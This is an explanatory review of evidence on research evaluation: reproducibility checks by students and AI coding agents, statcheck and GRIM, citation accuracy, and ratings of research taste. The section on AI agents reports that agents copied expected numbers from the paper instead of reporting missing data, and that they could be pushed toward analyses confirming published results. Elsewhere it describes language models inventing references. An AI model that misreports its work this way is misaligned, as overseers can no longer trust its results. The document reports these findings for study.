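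Most reports call for improvements to the authors' files. In the most recent year that Vilhuber and colleagues cover, the lab received 529 requests concerning 415 manuscripts, and the vast majority needed only one round. The changes were mostly fuller descriptions of the data and small repairs to the code, such as creating a missing folder.

The lab shows that undergraduates can do this work at high volume for years. It doesn't show how accurate they are on their own, because two people review each report and Vilhuber and colleagues do not count the mistakes these reviews catch. *Have an undergraduate student run it*, a guide for researchers preparing their files, says that undergraduates sometimes get things wrong. The lab still uses senior time, because the data editor reads every report instead of auditing a sample.

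### What the lab does not check

A successful run shows that the code produces the published tables, but not that the analysis was the right one. Suppose a paper compares wages in towns that adopted a policy with wages in towns that did not, and attributes the difference to the policy. If the adopting towns were already richer, the conclusion may be wrong, but the code will still produce the published difference and the paper will pass. The journal's reviewers have already judged the methods by then, and the lab does not reassess them.

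Vilhuber and colleagues acknowledge that files can be "reproducible, but wrong", but argue that complete files still make it easier for other researchers to find such errors. Re-running the files can also expose a serious problem. They believe a check before publication would have caught the problem that led to an article's retraction from the *Journal of Finance* two years after it appeared.

Students in the lab's workflow do not check working code for mistakes, either. They debug code that stops with an error and look for missing code, but a program that merges two datasets incorrectly and still prints the published numbers would probably pass.

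### Undergraduates with only the authors' files

Before the routine checks began, Herbert, Kingi and colleagues tested how well undergraduates could reproduce published results without the original authors' help (*The Reproducibility of Economics Research*, Banque de France working paper, 2021). They used papers published between 2009 and 2018 in one AEA journal, which required authors to post their data and code but did not systematically run the code. The students could repair the code and discuss problems with the team but could not contact the authors, and the team gave up on a problem after about a week.

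The team assessed 303 papers and had complete records of attempts on 180.

| Outcome | Papers | Share of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully reproduced, apart from minor rounding | 68 | 38% |
| Partly reproduced: the main results held but some numbers differed | 69 | 38% |
| Not reproduced | 25 | 14% |
| Turned out to need confidential data | 18 | 10% |

Without the 18 papers that needed confidential data, the rate of full reproduction was 42%.

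Some of the 25 failures were clearly not the students' fault. Four papers lacked data that should have been there, three had corrupted data, and one needed software that the team didn't have. Another failed because of an error in the code. The code had no comments, so the student who tried to fix it couldn't tell what the author had intended, though a more experienced economist might have.

In the other 16 failures, the code ran but produced different numbers, and the team found no convincing reason. Twelve of these papers came from 2011, half of those attempted from that year. This cluster may reflect how the team handled one batch of papers rather than anything unusual about research published in 2011.

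Herbert and colleagues tried to reproduce 36 of the papers more than once, and for 21 of them the attempts led to different verdicts. The authors' files were the same each time, so the difference must have come from the students, their supervisors or their computers. The team kept the more successful verdict, since one success is enough to show that a paper can be reproduced. But the other 144 papers had only one attempt each, and a second would probably have improved some of their verdicts.

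A student's failure to reproduce a result is weaker evidence than a success. Students can fail for many reasons, but they are unlikely to match a table of numbers by accident, unless the script only prints stored numbers. An organiser could accept one student's success but have a second student retry every failure before blaming the authors.

Some successful reproductions also required skill. Of the 68 papers that the team fully reproduced, 44 needed at most a change to the folder names in the code. The other 24 needed more complicated changes, such as debugging or replacing outdated commands.

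### Students who write their own code

A harder task is to reproduce a result from the data and the paper's description, without the authors' code. Gligorić, Piccardi and colleagues gave this task to master's students in a data analysis course at EPFL, a Swiss university (*In-class Data Analysis Replications*, 2023). The 354 students who agreed to take part each tried to reproduce two results from one of ten papers, first a basic figure or table and then a more advanced one.

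Reproducing the basic result took students 10.5 hours on average, and half finished within about 8. In surveys, 98% of students said they had reproduced the basic result at least roughly, and 87% said the same of the advanced one. "Roughly" meant that the numbers differed a little but still supported the paper's main findings. Only about 13% matched the advanced result exactly.

These rates would probably be lower for ordinary papers, because the instructors chose papers suited to the course and teaching assistants had already reproduced the results at least roughly. The students also judged their own success, though their grades did not depend on it.

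Gligorić and colleagues asked the students what might explain any differences from the published results. Students mentioned poor descriptions in 55% of their explanations, problems with the data in 30%, mistakes by the authors in 24% and their own lack of skill in 7%. Students may have caused more than 7% of the mismatches, because people often don't notice their own mistakes. When asked what they had found challenging, they mentioned a lack of expertise in 37% of the classified answers.

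About 36 students worked on each paper, so their verdicts can be compared. For one table in a paper about networks, 7% of students reported an exact match, 55% a rough match and 38% no match. Students also found a counting error in this paper that the teaching team already knew about. In another paper, students found a known mistake in cross-validation, which tests a model on data it was not trained on.

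Writing the analysis afresh can therefore catch some of the errors that code review would. If the authors counted something incorrectly, rerunning their code will repeat the error, but a student who counts independently may get a different number and ask why. An independent analysis takes longer than rerunning the code, though, and a mismatch can just as easily come from a vague description or the student's own error.

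### Teams with and without ChatGPT

In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026), Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues tested all three tasks in a randomised experiment. At seven events in 2024, they assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team seven hours to work on a published social-science study. Teams had to re-run a few important results, look for errors in the code or data, and propose and carry out two robustness tests. The participants ranged from master's students to professors, so the experiment measures the effect of AI assistance, not of seniority.

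Human-only teams could not use AI. AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as much as they liked. AI-led teams had to pass everything through ChatGPT and were not allowed to read the article, data or code themselves.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Re-running: teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Code review: minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
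| Code review: major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Robustness: teams that proposed two good tests | 88% | 86% | 63% |

Three of the organisers had already reproduced every selected result with only small changes, such as new file paths, so the failures were due to the teams rather than the papers. There were two failures among the human-only teams, three among the AI-assisted teams and 22 among the AI-led teams. Some of these teams might have succeeded with more than seven hours.

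Human-only teams and teams assisted by ChatGPT were about equally good at reproducing the numbers, but the human-only teams found more than twice as many major errors. Major errors were those that could affect the claims being tested, such as an important variable being defined incorrectly. The AI-assisted teams found slightly more minor errors, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Comparing the teams only on whether they reproduced the numbers would have missed this disadvantage of using ChatGPT.

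It is not clear why the assisted teams missed more errors. In later focus groups, their members said they had given ChatGPT small jobs, such as finding files and writing routine code, and that this had sped them up. But the assisted teams were not measurably faster than the human-only teams. Brodeur and colleagues also found no evidence that teams using AI reported more false errors, so their main problem was overlooking real ones.

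The robustness results are harder to interpret because the standard was fairly low. Brodeur and colleagues counted a test as good if it was clear, feasible, new and relevant to whether the study's method was credible. They also counted rerunning the analysis after trying to correct a major error. Nearly all the human-only and AI-assisted teams could meet this standard, but it does not measure whether they chose the most revealing test or would have known what to conclude if the result had changed.

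### AI agents that reproduce papers alone

The AI-led teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Brodeur and colleagues expected the 37% to be a lower bound. Agents have since become much better at re-running code. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents 221 tasks from 54 papers. Claude Code ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex ran OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, though newer models have since replaced both. The agents received the data and code with the authors' names removed, and had to produce specific results without human help.

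| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks answered correctly | 93.4% | 62.1% |
| Papers with every task correct | 78.0% | 35.8% |
| Tasks on which the agent could not produce an answer | 0% | 17.8% |

Apart from ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing, Alizadeh and colleagues included a result only if they had obtained it identically in three runs by hand, so the errors came from the agents. The agents probably did not succeed by remembering the papers from training. When given the papers' files, Claude Code could name the title, authors, journal and year for only 11% of them, and it did no worse on papers published after its training data ended.

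Much of Claude Code's advantage came from repairing files that would not run. Authors often leave out a required add-on or write code that works only with the folders on their own computer. *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (2026) cites an earlier finding that about 74% of shared scripts in the programming language R failed in a clean installation. The AEA's students spend part of their time on these problems, and Claude Code solved all of them in this test.

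*Scaling Reproducibility* describes an AI-assisted workflow that retrieves a paper's files, rebuilds the software setup, runs the code and compares the output with the published regression tables. Of 384 political-science studies, 251 had accessible files, and the workflow fully reproduced 237 of these (94%). The undergraduates studied by Herbert and colleagues reproduced 42%, but the papers, journals and definitions of success were different. Most of the studies the workflow did not reproduce had files that nobody could obtain, a problem that a better rater cannot fix.

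Agents do less well without the authors' code, and students would probably do less well on papers that nobody had selected for them. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) tested agents without the code, on a task similar to PaperBench's but for social science. After rounding, a little over 40% of the coefficients and standard errors that the strongest models produced exactly matched the published values. The models reproduced simple descriptive statistics more easily than main results, and single numbers more easily than whole tables or papers.

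### What a junior rater still adds

If the files are complete and the goal is only to re-run them, a good agent may leave a junior rater with little to do. Juniors are more useful for obtaining data, since some datasets require registration, an application or a signed agreement. In Herbert and colleagues' sample, about a third of the papers relied on confidential or proprietary data. Alizadeh and colleagues collected the files beforehand and tested their agents without web access, so their experiment did not test whether agents can obtain data.

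Someone also has to check that the agent computed the number. Alizadeh and colleagues repeated their test with the published paper among the files. Overall accuracy rose slightly, to 94.5% for Claude Code and 65.4% for Codex. But on the ten impossible tasks, where the right answer was that nobody could reproduce the result, Claude Code's accuracy fell from 100% to 63.3% and Codex's from 100% to 90.0%. The agents tended to copy the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that the data or code was missing. Ten tasks is a small sample, but this is the same mistake as passing a script that prints stored numbers.

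One remedy is to withhold the paper from the agent. A junior rater could list the results to reproduce without giving their values, let the agent run the code, and then compare the output with the published tables. The junior rater could also read the agent's log to check that the numbers came from the data, and investigate any mismatch before the team attributes it to the authors.

The newest comparison for code review here is Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, which used models from 2024. Current models are probably much better at finding errors, but Alizadeh and colleagues did not test this. There is also little evidence about juniors. The teams that found the most major errors included professors and postdoctoral researchers, and the AEA's students mainly check that code is complete and runs. The best sign that juniors can find substantive mistakes is that EPFL students found two that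 their instructors already knew about.

Cheap computing helps most with robustness testing, because an agent can try hundreds of versions of an analysis. But that also makes it easier to find a version that gives the desired answer. Alizadeh and colleagues found that subtle changes in the wording of an agent's instructions could push it to search for an analysis that confirmed the published result. A senior rater could guard against this by listing the reasonable alternative analyses before anyone runs them, and requiring the student or agent to report every result.

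## Can statistics and citations be checked without expertise in the field?

A rater who has only the paper, without its data or code, can still check its numbers against each other and its citations against their sources. Both kinds of checking range from work that a program can do to questions on which specialists disagree. Much of the statistical work between these extremes requires training in statistics rather than experience in the field, so a rater who is new to the field can still be an expert at it.

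### Recomputing a p-value

Papers in psychology often report results in a form such as "t(28) = 2.14, p = .04". The 2.14 is the test statistic, which measures the size of an effect relative to its uncertainty. The 28 is the degrees of freedom, which depends on the number of observations. The p-value is the chance of getting a test statistic at least this far from zero if there is no real effect, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05. The first two numbers determine the third:

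p = 2 × P(T₂₈ ≥ 2.14) ≈ 0.041

Here T₂₈ follows the t distribution with 28 degrees of freedom, and doubling the probability counts effects in both directions.

A free program called statcheck does this calculation for whole papers. It converts the article to plain text, searches for results in the standard format, recalculates each p-value, and compares it with the printed one (Nuijten and Polanin, 2020). It allows for rounding and for tests that count effects in only one direction. It flags a mismatch as an inconsistency, or as a gross inconsistency if the mismatch changes whether the result is significant. In the example above, a printed p of .01 would be an inconsistency and a printed p of .06 would be a gross one.

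In a comparison with manual checking, statcheck caught 85.3% to 100% of inconsistencies, depending on the settings, and correctly passed 96% to 100% of consistent results. But it can only check results it can read. *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* describes a validation in which statcheck read 67.5% of the results that people had found by hand. It mostly missed results in tables and results with an extra number in the middle. *Evaluation of JATSdecoder as an automated text extraction tool for statistical results* reports that it read 58% of results (648 of 1,120) in another comparison. If errors are equally common in the results it can't read, statcheck would catch only about half to two-thirds of all inconsistencies.

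Even so, the program found at least one inconsistency in 49.6% of the 16,695 psychology articles whose results it could read, and a gross inconsistency in about one in eight. The gross inconsistencies tended to make results look significant when they weren't. Nuijten and Polanin also ran the program on 402 meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. Only 87 had results in a readable format, and 39% of those had an inconsistency.

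Using statcheck before publication seems to reduce statistical inconsistencies. *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline* (2024) compared more than 7,000 articles from two psychology journals that adopted the program and two similar journals that did not. Inconsistencies fell considerably faster in the journals that adopted it. The journals chose whether to use statcheck, so other changes there could explain part of the difference.

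The main objection to statcheck is that it can't handle corrected p-values. *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (Schmidt, 2016) gives an example from a paper Schmidt co-wrote, which reported F(3, 21) = 3.37, p = .053, where F is a test statistic for comparing several averages at once. Statcheck calculated p = .038 and flagged a gross inconsistency. The researchers had raised the p-value to correct for a violated assumption and, as is customary, printed the original degrees of freedom. If they had wrongly left out the correction, the numbers would have matched and statcheck would have passed the result.

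The program flagged four real mistakes and 14 correct results in that paper, and one real mistake and 16 correct results in a second paper. By these counts, it flagged 17% of the correct results it read in one paper and 32% in the other, compared with at most 4% in the validation. The two papers show that the program's accuracy depends on how often a field uses such corrections, although they are by one researcher and are not a fair sample.

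A junior rater could clear up many of these false alarms by searching the paper for the name of a correction. Nuijten and Polanin suggest that authors also print the corrected degrees of freedom, which would prevent some false alarms. Neither step would help with a paper that needed a correction but didn't make one.

### Impossible means

The GRIM test (short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means") is simpler still. Suppose 20 people each answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, and the paper reports a mean of 3.47. The answers must add up to a whole number, but a mean of 3.47 would require a total of 69.4. The nearest possible totals, 69 and 70, give means of 3.45 and 3.50, so 3.47 is impossible.

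This check takes no knowledge of the field, but the rater has to know how many whole numbers went into the mean. If one person skipped the question, the other 19 answers could add up to 66, and 66/19 rounds to 3.47. If each person's score was the average of five questions, the mean would come from 100 whole numbers, and 3.47 would also be possible. A failed test is therefore a reason to ask the authors what they did. *Tools of the data detective* says an inconsistent mean probably reflects carelessness and only rarely dishonesty.

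The test is also less useful for larger samples. If a mean of *n* whole-number answers is printed to two decimal places and *n* is below 100, only *n* of every 100 printed values are possible. A random misprint would fail the test about 80% of the time with 20 answers and 20% of the time with 80. With 100 or more answers, every two-decimal mean is possible. *Statistical heartburn* applied GRIM and a related test for standard deviations to four papers from Cornell University's Food and Brand Lab. The tests suited these papers because nearly all the means and standard deviations came from groups of fewer than 100.

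### What matching numbers can hide

Neither program can check whether the researchers used the right test. *Statistical Reporting Quality in Physical Medicine and Rehabilitation Journals* examined 433 articles from rehabilitation journals. It found inconsistent p-values in only 2.1% of them, but tests applied without checking how the data were distributed in 19.9%, and no explanation of the sample size in 40.2%.

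A junior rater could look for these omissions with a checklist, but a ticked box may not show that the work was done correctly. In *Common misconceptions held by health researchers when interpreting linear regression assumptions*, Jones, Barnett and Vagenas (2025) had statisticians examine 95 papers that used linear regression, which fits a line relating an outcome to one or more other variables. The method assumes that the residuals, the gaps between the data and the fitted line, follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, but it doesn't assume this of the outcome itself. Of the 28 papers that reported checking for normality, only five correctly checked the residuals. A rater who asked "Did the authors check for normality?" would have passed all 28. Adding "of the residuals" to the question would fix this, but someone with statistical training would have to write it that way.

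Dependent data can be harder to spot. Suppose a study takes ten blood-pressure readings from each of 20 patients and analyses them as if they came from 200 people. Its p-values will usually be too small, but statcheck won't flag them, because it only checks that they match the reported test statistics and degrees of freedom. A rater with some statistical training can notice repeated readings in the methods section, but may need knowledge of the field to suspect less obvious links, such as many of the patients having the same doctor.

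A rater also can't tell from the numbers whether researchers chose a comparison after seeing the results. If researchers make 20 independent comparisons and no effect is real, the chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. They can then report that comparison accurately and leave out the other 19. If they registered a plan in advance, a junior rater can compare it with the paper, although Chauvin and colleagues' first-time reviewers caught only 61% of changed main outcomes this way. If there is no registered plan, *Can I trust this paper?* (Anikin, 2025) recommends looking for signs such as convoluted theories that seem to have been made up after the fact, but a rater needs to know the field to tell a convoluted theory from one that is merely complicated.

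Statisticians don't always agree either. Jones and colleagues let their raters exclude a paper if it reported no linear regression results. Of the original 100 papers, ten were excluded by at least one rater, but only one was excluded by all three.

### What specialist statistical reviewers add

Ordinary reviewers miss many serious errors. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment in which researchers planted nine major errors in each of three papers and sent the papers to reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. On average, the reviewers found about three of the nine.

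Some journals add a reviewer who looks mainly at the statistics. Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007) tested this at a Spanish medical journal in *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*. They randomly assigned 129 manuscripts to ordinary review by two clinicians, the same review plus a statistical reviewer, review by clinicians given a suggested reporting checklist, or review with both additions. Two evaluators who did not know the assignments scored each manuscript on 36 items before and after review, for a total between 36 and 180.

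Adding a statistical reviewer improved the score by 5.5 points, with a margin of error of about 1.2. This benefit is clear but small, about 4% of the scale's range, and part of it may come from having a third reviewer of any kind. The biggest gains were in the description of statistical methods, the clarity of the reported results and the study design. Suggesting a checklist added 0.9 points, which could be due to chance. The scale mostly measures how well a paper reports its research, so a higher score doesn't mean that the conclusions became more accurate.

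Among these reviewers, those with formal degrees in statistics had an average age of about 33, much younger than those who came to statistics from medicine or biology. Cobo and colleagues did not report whether the younger reviewers did as well as the older ones. If the younger ones did, journals could get much of this help from people early in their careers who have studied statistics.

Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, combined this trial with an earlier one at the same journal and found that a statistical reviewer improved manuscripts by 0.58 standard deviations. Checklists did not improve manuscripts, and training did not improve reviewers' reports. Training and checklists did help the novice raters that da Costa and Chauvin studied, but those novices had to answer every item, whereas Cobo and colleagues only suggested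 a checklist and never found out whether the reviewers used it. The training trials also differed in scoring whole reports instead of answers to specific questions.

Hardwicke and Goodman (2020) surveyed 107 leading biomedical journals in *How often do leading biomedical journals use statistical experts*. Only 23% had a statistical specialist review every article, and 34% rarely or never used one. Among the 71 journals that used them more often, 73% of editors said at least half of these reviews led to important changes. Editors also thought specialists improved the interpretation of results and the discussion of limitations. These are editors' opinions, and journals that value statistical review may have been more likely to respond.

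Statistical reviewers still need some knowledge of the subject. Hardwicke and Goodman warn that reviewers from outside the journal may lack it, and *Statistical reviewing for a medical journal* advises reviewers to decide from the abstract whether they know the clinical context well enough to continue. Reviewers without statistical training sometimes object to correct analyses, as *Data integrity in Prosthodontics* notes, and a junior rater with a checklist could make the same mistake.

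Juniors could do more after the review by checking whether requested changes were made, which takes much less expertise than knowing which changes to request. Hardwicke and Goodman describe an emergency-medicine journal that still printed many of the errors its statistical reviewers had flagged. Some authors said they had fixed problems when they hadn't, some ignored the comments, and some comments never reached the authors.

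### Four questions about a citation

Asking whether a citation is correct combines four questions:

| Question | Example of a fault | What a rater needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Nobody ever published the cited paper | A search |
| Are its details right? | The year or an author's name is wrong | The published record |
| Does it support the claim? | The claim concerns 42 patients, but the source describes 42 abscesses in 40 patients | The source, and enough knowledge to follow it |
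| Is it the right source to cite? | The authors leave out a later study that contradicts it | Knowledge of the literature |

Until recently, reviewers had little reason to ask whether a source existed. Language models can invent references that look real, and authors who use these models don't always check them. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes Topaz and colleagues' study of about 2.5 million biomedical papers, which found that the share with invented references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. The papers had about 50 references each, so even at the latest rate a rater would have to look up roughly 14,000 references to find one affected paper, and a program therefore needs to do the first search.

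The problem seems to be more common in AI research. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of these papers were at EMNLP 2025, the most recent of the three conferences. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) cites an investigation that found at least one AI hallucination in 60 of 300 papers sampled from submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

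Someone still has to check what a program flags. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) started with 464 suspect references in computing-education papers and confirmed only 30 as invented after a cautious manual check. A junior rater can do this work, since it is mostly searching for titles and comparing names, dates and journals. *CiteCheck* (2026) describes an AI tool that makes similar checks and sorts references into exact matches, minor errors and major errors.

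General-purpose language models have done badly at telling valid references from invalid ones. *GhostCite* (2026) asked 13 models to judge 100 references, half of them valid, with online search turned on. Their average accuracy was 38%, worse than guessing. The best model reached 56%, rejecting all 50 invalid references but also 44 of the 50 valid ones. The test dates from early 2026, and newer models may do better.

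### Does the source support the claim?

Long before language models, many citations did not support the claims attached to them. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that checked about 32,000 citations in medical papers. They estimated that 16.9% were wrong in some way and 8.0% were seriously wrong, which usually means the source did not support the claim at all.

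An earlier analysis, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), put these figures at 25.4% and 11.9%. The difference is probably due to a change in method, not to authors becoming more careful. Papers often cite the same source several times, and some studies counted only the sources, not each citation. The newer analysis adjusted for this, and when Baethge and Jergas adjusted the earlier studies in the same way, the overall error rate was 17.0%. They found no improvement since research on the subject began in the 1980s.

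In the seven studies that measured agreement between checkers, kappa averaged 0.73 and ranged from 0.61 to 0.96. That is far higher than the 0.17 that Bornmann and colleagues found for reviewers judging whole manuscripts. The other 39 studies gave no figure, and the seven that did may have been more careful. Baethge and Jergas concede that checking always involves some personal judgment, but say that in their experience it is often straightforward. They did not compare junior checkers with senior ones.

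AI checkers seem to have more trouble judging support than these human raters do. *GANDR* (2026) compared an AI tool with two law-trained annotators on statements from AI-written legal answers. The possible labels were supported, partly supported, unsupported and miscited. The tool chose the same label as the annotators 45.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.275. The tool and the annotators often agreed that a statement lacked full support but disagreed about what was wrong with it, so the tool may be better at flagging doubtful statements than at identifying the problem. The researchers deliberately included equal numbers of all four labels, which probably made the sample harder to judge than an ordinary set of citations.

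*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found that AI still has difficulty checking whether a legal source supports a claim, even when the source is already known, because a source can be about the right topic without supporting the claim. Models do better with specific questions. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4 Turbo, a much older model, answered eight set questions about weather-modelling articles with 86–98% accuracy. It also cites a study of seven models in which 50–90% of responses were not fully supported by the models' own citations. A junior rater could ask an AI tool for the exact passage that supports a claim and then read that passage in the source.

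A junior rater can partly check whether a source is the right one to cite. About 5% of the citations that Baethge and Jergas analysed pointed to a paper that had taken the claim from another source, and a junior rater can follow such a citation back to the original study. It is much harder to notice that an important source is missing, and none of the 46 studies measured how often this happens.

### Law reviews

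Students at US law reviews, the journals published by law schools, check every citation, which is the work the proposal would give to junior raters. They also choose which articles to publish, and so do much of what it would leave to senior raters.

Critics of student-edited law reviews mostly object to students choosing the articles. Potuto (2016), in *Whose Article Is It Anyway?*, sees some merit in the complaint that students are poorly placed to judge an article's substance and tend to prefer fashionable topics. *The Law Review Project* (2018) points out that someone who has read little of the existing scholarship can only guess whether an argument is new. In interviews for Balls & Strikes' *How the Law Review Grind Makes Legal Scholarship Worse*, nearly a dozen current and former editors said that nobody asked them to examine an article's substance and that they often felt pressure not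 to. After accepting an article, they mainly corrected the text and checked citations.

There is also some evidence of favouritism. The Harvard Crimson describes a study by Yoon, which found that law reviews favour articles by professors at their own schools, and that other authors cite these articles less. But this may have little to do with the editors' inexperience, since senior editors can favour their colleagues too. *The Law Review Project* argues that peer review has comparable problems, because senior reviewers have a personal and professional stake in their field's existing ideas.

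*Purpose Over Prestige* argues that students should have a role in choosing articles because law reviews exist to teach them and the work introduces them to topics they would not otherwise meet. That is a good reason for students to take part, but it doesn't show that they choose well. Some law reviews now ask professors to advise on which articles to accept, which brings them closer to the proposed split. *The Law Review Project* considers this an imperfect solution as well.

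## Can importance, novelty and taste be rated reliably by anyone?

The proposal to split evaluation reserves senior raters' time for judging importance, novelty and research taste, which makes sense only if seniors judge these better than others would. Critics of student-edited law reviews make a similar assumption, that professors would choose better articles. But peer reviewers agree only modestly about significance and excitement once we correct for chance, so seniors may not be reliable on these questions either.

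### Choosing between AI safety proposals

The ten researchers in *TASTE* gave each model-written proposal an overall score from 1 to 5, and rated their confidence in each set of three as weak, medium or strong. Baig and colleagues then took pairs of proposals from the same set and checked how often one researcher's preference matched those of the two researchers in the other discussion pair, which would happen half the time by chance.

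| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Researchers working alone agreed 53% of the time, barely more than chance. The headline figure of 68% comes from both adding a discussion and dropping every judgment made without strong confidence. Discussion alone did not raise agreement. Only 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion had strong confidence, so the 68% has a margin of error of at least 11 percentage points.

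Among confident researchers, discussion seems to do more than add a second opinion. When Baig and colleagues averaged the two partners' earlier scores, agreement was 57%.

### Why 77% is too flattering

Baig and colleagues wanted to test AI models on pairs with a clear answer, so they filtered further, keeping only pairs where one researcher had strong confidence in both scores after discussion and the scores differed by at least two points. They also allowed pairs from different sets, which gave 166 pairs. Four proposals each appeared in 21 to 40 of these pairs, so the team capped every proposal at ten appearances, which left 92 pairs. On these, other researchers' scores agreed with the confident researcher's 77% of the time.

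The two-point rule raised agreement from 64% to 79% for pairs from different sets by keeping only pairs that are easier to judge. But someone choosing between two ordinary proposals will seldom see a two-point gap, because 72% of all the scores in the study were 2 or 3.

One researcher also supplied about 40% of the 92 preferences. Without the pairs containing the four most common proposals, agreement was about 70%. Baig and colleagues left out seven pairs on which the other researchers' scores were tied, although a tie also means that those researchers failed to see a clear difference.

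Some features of the study tend to lower the measured agreement. When the proposals in a pair came from different sets, their scores often came from two people, who may use the scale differently. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals, according to Baig and colleagues' summary. All the proposals also came from one AI system after several rounds of selection, so they were probably closer in quality than normal submissions. Still, 53% is a better guide than 77% to how often two researchers would agree about an unfiltered pair like these.

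The best of the 19 AI models tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the 92 pairs, and the worst matched them on 41%. Each figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, so most of the models may have done no better than chance. The comparison with the researchers' 77% also favours the researchers somewhat, because only they had discussed the proposals with a partner.

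### Did the parts of a proposal behave differently?

The researchers scored two parts of each proposal separately: the high-level idea, which covers the problem, question and intended result, and the approach, which covers the planned experiments. If the approach is easier to check than the idea, researchers should agree about it more. But in *TASTE*, Baig and colleagues report agreement only for the overall score, so we can't tell whether the researchers agreed more about the approach. The instructions also told researchers that the approach score usually goes along with the score for the research question, which may have discouraged them from scoring the two independently.

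The recorded discussions are more informative. An AI model sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause:

| Main cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, novelty and tractability (how doable the project is) | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
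| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question it was written for | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

About a third of the disagreements came from misreading, confusing text or earlier work that a rater didn't know about, and only about a fifth were clearly about what matters most. Much of what looks like disagreement about taste therefore comes from raters having different information. Before a senior rater sees a proposal, a junior rater could prevent some of this by summarising it, asking its author what confusing passages mean, and searching the literature.

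The researchers had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, and some would count as junior raters elsewhere. *TASTE* therefore doesn't show how well a researcher with fifteen years' experience would have done.

### Editors against doctoral students

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) compared senior and junior raters directly. They reduced each of 120 recent management articles to a short pitch containing only its research question and theoretical framing, and asked two panels to sort the pitches into four levels of quality. One panel had 48 journal editors and editorial board members, and the other had 174 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers. A rating counted as correct if it matched the tier of the journal that had published the article.

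| | Editors and board members | Junior researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Average individual accuracy | 36.2% | 31.7% |
| Accuracy of the majority vote, without ties | 41.6% | 40.8% |

Guessing would score 25%. Each pitch had about 21 junior ratings and only three senior ones, which helps the juniors' majority vote. But when Gong and colleagues drew junior panels as small as the senior ones, they still found no detectable difference in accuracy between the two groups. Neither career stage, familiarity with the topic nor confidence predicted accuracy.

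The editors' labels showed almost no agreement beyond chance (Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.047). Agreement was higher when nearby labels counted as smaller disagreements than distant ones (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.307). The editors therefore had some shared sense of which ideas were better, but set different thresholds for each level. They would probably agree more if they ranked ideas instead of labeling them.

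This is the most direct evidence here against reserving judgments of importance for senior raters, though the test was hard. Journals also consider methods and results, which the raters did not see, so even a perfect judge of ideas would have made mistakes. But the pitches contained more information than people used. Four AI models that Gong and colleagues trained on the publication records of other management articles sorted 55% to 59% of the same pitches correctly. These models may have learned to recognise good ideas, or only which topics and styles the top journals tend to accept.

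### Rating an idea before and after someone tries it

Rating an idea partly means predicting what will happen when someone carries it out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested such predictions in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, using ideas for research on language models from an earlier study by the same team. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), more than 100 researchers wrote and reviewed ideas for that earlier study, and 79 of them reviewed blind. The reviewers judged the AI-written ideas more novel than the human ones.

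In the follow-up, 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. They spent 103 hours on average and could change experimental details but not the core method. Another 58 researchers then reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
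|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Before the experiments, reviewers preferred the AI ideas on all four measures. Afterwards they slightly preferred the human ideas, though with 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. An idea's scores before and after were mostly only weakly correlated. For the excitement of AI ideas the correlation was moderately negative: the AI ideas that reviewers found most exciting beforehand tended to produce less exciting projects.

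The fall in effectiveness scores is easy to explain, because the first reviewers had to guess whether a method would work. The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, since running an experiment doesn't change what other people have published. The second group of reviewers may have known more of the earlier work, or disappointing results may have lowered their opinion of everything else. Under either explanation, a novelty score depends on more than how new the idea is.

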